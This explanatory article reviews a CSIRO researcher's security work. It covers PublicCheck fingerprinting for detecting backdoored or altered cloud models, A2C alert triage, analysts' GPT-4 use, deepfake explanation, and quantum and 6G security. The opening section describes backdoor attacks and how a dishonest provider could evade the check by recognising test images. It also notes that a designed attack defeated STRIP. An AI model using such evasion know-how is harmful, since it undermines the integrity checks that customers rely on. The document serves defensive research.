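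To make its test images, PublicCheck uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. PublicCheck changes the code gradually until the original model gives the rebuilt image a different label, which shows where the boundary between the two labels is. It then generates random variations around that point and discards any that look unnatural. The remaining images and the original model's labels for them form a fingerprint. A customer sends a few of these images to the cloud service, and a single wrong label means that someone has changed the model.

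The team tested PublicCheck on models for digits, photographs and faces that had been altered by three kinds of backdoor attack and by compression. Five queries were enough to detect every altered model. Querying with randomly chosen ordinary images detected only 10 to 20% of the backdoored models. Sensitive Sample, an earlier method that needs full access to the model, did about as well as PublicCheck on backdoors but worse on compression. With two queries to a compressed CIFAR-10 model, Sensitive Sample detected 84.4% of changes and PublicCheck detected 98%.

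On a laptop with a graphics processor, making a test image took about two seconds for digits and small photographs and nine seconds for faces. Without the graphics processor, a face image took 59 seconds. The check takes less than a second for five images.

A dishonest provider could defeat the scheme by recognising the test images and answering them with the original model. The team trained a classifier to tell test images from normal ones, and it did no better than chance. They also let the attacker train on up to 2,000 leaked test images per class. The altered model then passed fewer than 2% of newly generated tests, so generating fresh images for each customer is an important part of the design.

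PublicCheck still depends on an honest party to run an independent server, which holds the original model and a sample of its training data and produces the fingerprints. The Trust Extension Device relied on its certifying authority in much the same way. PublicCheck also compares the deployed model only with the version that the developer supplied, so a model that already contained a backdoor at that point would pass.

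## Current work and stated views on securing AI

### Nepal's account of the field

In his 2025 keynote at the Australasian Conference on Information Security and Privacy, Nepal divided the field into three areas. STRIP and PublicCheck belong to the one he calls the security and safety of AI systems. It covers backdoors, poisoned training data, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). Another area is the use of AI for cybersecurity, such as detecting malware, phishing and vulnerable code, or sharing work with human analysts. The third is reducing AI's risks so that organisations can adopt it safely. Among these risks, Nepal listed deepfakes, the actions of AI agents and the larger scale of harm that automation makes possible. He said the aim of all this work was national productivity and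 competitiveness, so he was presenting security as a way for the country to use more AI.

His own views are otherwise hard to find, and CSIRO's announcements about his current projects mostly quote his colleagues. Searches found no public statement by him on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on people losing control of AI.

In April 2023, CSIRO responded to a government discussion paper on cyber security strategy, and the response lists Nepal and his colleague Liming Zhu as its main authors. It is the closest thing to a stated view from Nepal on regulation, though it gives CSIRO's position, which may not be his own on every point. Zhu and Nepal (2023), in *CSIRO Submission to 2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Discussion Paper*, argued that agreeing on common standards is only a first step. Many standards are deliberately vague so that they don't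 go out of date, and small companies can't afford the consultants who certify compliance. They wanted standards that software can read and tools for testing whether a product meets them.

They also wrote that organisations manage cyber, privacy and AI risks in separate units, although the same safeguards, such as a reliable record of where data, code and models came from, often serve all three. They agreed that wider mandatory reporting of incidents would improve public understanding of ransomware. They answered only "Nil Response" when the government asked whether Australia should have a Cyber Security Act or ban ransom payments.

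### Alert fatigue and the A2C framework

Much of Nepal's recent work on AI for cybersecurity concerns the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Monitoring tools send these teams more alerts than they can examine properly, and many are false alarms. This causes alert fatigue, in which overloaded analysts miss the alerts that matter. In *Collaborative Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, the abstract of a January keynote, Nepal (2026) called alert fatigue a growing challenge and noted increasing calls to address it with AI, particularly large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on using AI to sort alerts, going back to 2015, in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

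A2C is a proposal for deciding which alerts a machine should handle. Nepal was the third of its four authors. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A2C*, started from a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which assign even a completely new kind of attack to one of the categories they already know. Their framework handles each alert as follows:

1. A program called the rejector scores how closely the alert resembles the classifier's training data. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier decides alone. This is automation.
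2. If the score is too low, the rejector defers to a human expert. The expert sees the reasons for the deferral, the classifier's probabilities and outside information, such as reports on current threats.
3. If the expert can't decide either, the expert and an AI "collaborator" explore the case together. Either can suggest further analysis, and they continue until the expert reaches a decision.

The rejector has to learn only from familiar examples because no samples of future attacks exist. The best rejector for each dataset was correct about 93% to 96% of the time.

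Tariq and colleagues tested the framework on three sets of images and KDD Cup 99, a collection of network traffic records from 1999. They divided the classes in each dataset into three groups: those the AI could identify, those only an expert might identify, and those neither could. With handwritten digits, for example, the AI could identify the even numbers, the expert might also identify 1, 3 and 5, and neither could identify 7 or 9.

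The "expert" was a simulation that recognised whichever classes the team assigned to it, and no people took part. For joint exploration, the team assumed that the expert would resolve 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the cases that reached it. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a system raises false alarms or misses real cases. Its deferral and exploration results are for the most capable simulated expert.

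| Dataset | Automation only | With deferral | Exploration resolves half | Exploration resolves all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 48.99% | 77.42% | 86.26% | 95.10% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 43.93% | 70.76% | 78.96% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 37.38% | 64.75% | 72.99% | 81.24% |
| KDD Cup 99 (network traffic) | 33.43% | 35.18% | 65.71% | 96.24% |

Automation scored badly largely because of how the team built the test. On CIFAR-10, the classifier scored 74.76% on the classes it knew and exactly half that overall, presumably because half the test images came from classes it had never seen. Deferral helped a good deal with images but hardly at all with network traffic, where 5,012 records belonged to classes that only the expert knew and 107,474 to classes that neither the expert nor the classifier knew.

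The gains from joint exploration follow directly from the assumed success rate. On CIFAR-10, resolving every case adds 16.49 percentage points to the score for deferral, and resolving half adds half as much. The last two columns therefore show how much joint exploration would raise the score if it worked, but they don't provide evidence that it works.

A second experiment came closer to testing that. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4 play three security analysts with different levels of experience. Each analyst discussed possible intrusions with another copy of GPT-4 playing the collaborator. A correct answer scored one point and a recommendation of caution scored half. The best pairs scored 85.7% on unfamiliar attacks, with five correct answers and two recommendations of caution. When the analysts could draw only on the AI's own knowledge, the best score was 42.9%.

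These are very small numbers, and the scoring favored suspicious answers. The unfamiliar set had one example of each of seven kinds of intrusion and no normal traffic, so a program that always answered "intrusion" would have scored 100%, and one that always advised caution would have scored 50%. Tariq and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate responses, and they planned to repeat the work with human experts.

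In his keynote, Nepal said that A2C's results showed improved accuracy and user satisfaction. The 2024 experiments had no human users, so they can't support the claim about satisfaction. The evidence may be in the 2025 journal version. He also said the framework supports decisions about phishing, which the 2024 paper had left to future work.

### How analysts used GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how people and AI share this work. It examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, which monitors other organisations' systems around the clock. Nepal was the fifth of seven authors, and his CSIRO profile lists the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

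The analysts volunteered and could ask anything, but company policy barred them from submitting confidential data. GPT-4 ran in a browser window with no access to the internet or eSentire's systems. Three researchers first classified a shared sample of queries separately, and their agreement was strong. They then classified each query by its wording, its subject and the task behind it.

The most common task, at 31% of queries, was understanding or writing computer commands. Many analysts pasted in an unfamiliar command from a log and asked what it did, because they needed to know whether it was part of an attack. Another 22% of queries were about writing, such as "make this better", and 11% concerned code. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 75% had only two or three, although the longest had 37 over 12 days.

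Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the system only lightly. A few seem to have given up after a bad experience, including one who stopped after two wrong answers in a row, but others kept using it despite errors.

Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues concluded that analysts wanted evidence and context, and preferred to decide for themselves. The researchers recommend that AI tools show evidence first and leave out labels such as "malicious" by default. Similarly, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) states that studies consistently find that practitioners see AI as an aid to their work, not as an autonomous system.

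The 4% figure has other possible explanations, however. GPT-4 couldn't see the rest of the investigation, so analysts may have avoided asking for verdicts that it had too little information to give. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, such as an apparent attempt to log in without a password, so analysts may have received a verdict, or help reaching one, without asking.

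The study also did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right, or whether analysts worked faster or made better decisions. Singh and colleagues acknowledged this and added that analysts may have used GPT-4 partly because it was new. In CSIRO's publicity for the study, *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), co-author Mohan Baruwal Chhetri said the approach "frees up time for higher-value tasks", which may be true, but the study did not test it. The next phase will use two years of data and include analysts' own accounts of their experience.

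In A2C, a machine handles an alert first and brings in a person when its confidence is low. The process at eSentire was close to the reverse, with analysts using the machine during investigations they had already begun. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well analysts would work with a system that closes routine alerts by itself. Automatic closure would presumably provide most of the relief from alert fatigue.

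### The RAIR Centre and explaining deepfakes

Nepal's work on deepfakes is connected to his role at the Responsible AI Research (RAIR) Centre in Adelaide. CSIRO and the University of Adelaide, now Adelaide University, launched the centre in December 2024 with the South Australian government. The partners pledged A$20 million, with A$10 million from the university and A$5 million each from CSIRO and the state, according to InDaily's *Australian research centre launched to tackle responsible AI* (2024).

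The centre has four research themes. Nepal co-leads the one on misinformation with Simon Lucey, a computer vision researcher who directs the university's Australian Institute for Machine Learning. Adelaide University's *Team* page also lists Nepal among the centre's overall leaders. The other themes cover AI that acts in the physical world, AI that can reason about cause and effect, and evaluating AI systems for safety. One aim of the evaluation theme, shared with A2C, is AI that can recognise when it knows too little and ask a person for help.

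The misinformation theme seems to have broadened since the launch. CSIRO (2024) described it as finding ways to attribute trusted data sources to AI-generated content. Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* page now describes it as both tracing where AI-generated content came from and detecting fake or manipulated content. The two tasks need different methods. Tracing relies on a trustworthy record of a file's history, which many files will lack. Detection needs only the file, but its methods must be updated as new ways of making fakes appear.

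A deepfake detector that only labels a video "fake" gives a journalist no way to check the answer or defend it to an editor. In his keynote, Nepal presented DF-P2E, a system that Tariq and colleagues designed for journalists, investigators and forensic analysts. It adds three layers of explanation to a detector's answer so that users can question it. A saliency map highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the detector, a caption describes them in words, and a longer narrative explains why they suggest a fake.

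Each layer may also introduce errors. The caption could misdescribe what the map highlights, and the narrative could give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the detector's decision. A user study of a different system, *LayLens* (2025), found that simple explanations tied to the image reduced mental effort and increased users' confidence, but greater confidence only helps if the detector is right. A stronger test would check whether people spot more of the detector's mistakes with an explanation than without one.

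Other researchers are now working on the same problem. Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues set up a competition in which each entry must label an image as real or fake and give two explanations, a detailed one for technical users and a brief one for everyone else (*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, 2026).

### Quantum machine learning and 6G

Nepal's most ambitious claim in the keynote was that quantum machine learning, which uses quantum effects to process data, is "highly resilient against adversarial and cyber attacks". In an adversarial attack, someone alters an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The usual defence is to train the classifier better, but Nepal objected in his slides that this "does NOT guarantee trust". He proposed quantum machine learning as an alternative and illustrated it with a graph of accuracy against attack strength, comparing a "quantum shield"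 with conventional technology. The Australian Army and the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a defence innovation body, are supporting the work with more than A$4 million.

The objection to conventional training is reasonable, because training can prepare a model for the attacks its developers thought of, but an attacker can try others. The same objection applies to the quantum alternative. Its high resilience is not a guarantee, because a graph of accuracy against attack strength covers only the attacks tested. STRIP also did well in tests until researchers designed an attack to evade it.

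A convincing test would use an attacker who knows the defence and designs attacks against the quantum model itself. It would also compare that model with the best conventionally trained model, on images of a realistic size. Even a good result wouldn't show that the quantum model resists backdoors, since it also learns from data that someone could poison. For now, the claim comes from the group developing the technology, and outside researchers need to test it.

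The group also works on a more established quantum problem. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, but the newer methods designed to resist such computers have had less testing and may contain undiscovered flaws. The group and the Australian company Penten developed MIKA, a virtual private network that combines current encryption with these newer methods to avoid introducing new weaknesses during the change.

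Mobile networks need the same upgrade, and the Department of Home Affairs has partly funded the group's work on quantum-safe 5G and 6G protocols. This work includes a way to stop callers from faking their numbers, a common method in phone scams. The department's A$12.25 million 6G security program with CSIRO has about three times the stated funding for quantum AI and more than half the amount the partners pledged to the RAIR Centre.

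The government is funding the 6G program to make future networks secure by design and to help shape international standards in line with Australian values. In their 2023 submission, Zhu and Nepal explained that CSIRO usually contributes to standards through individual experts, who have limited time and no mandate to represent a wider position. A funded program lets the agency support its proposals with its own research, and Zhu and Nepal recommended similar programs for other standards that matter to Australia.
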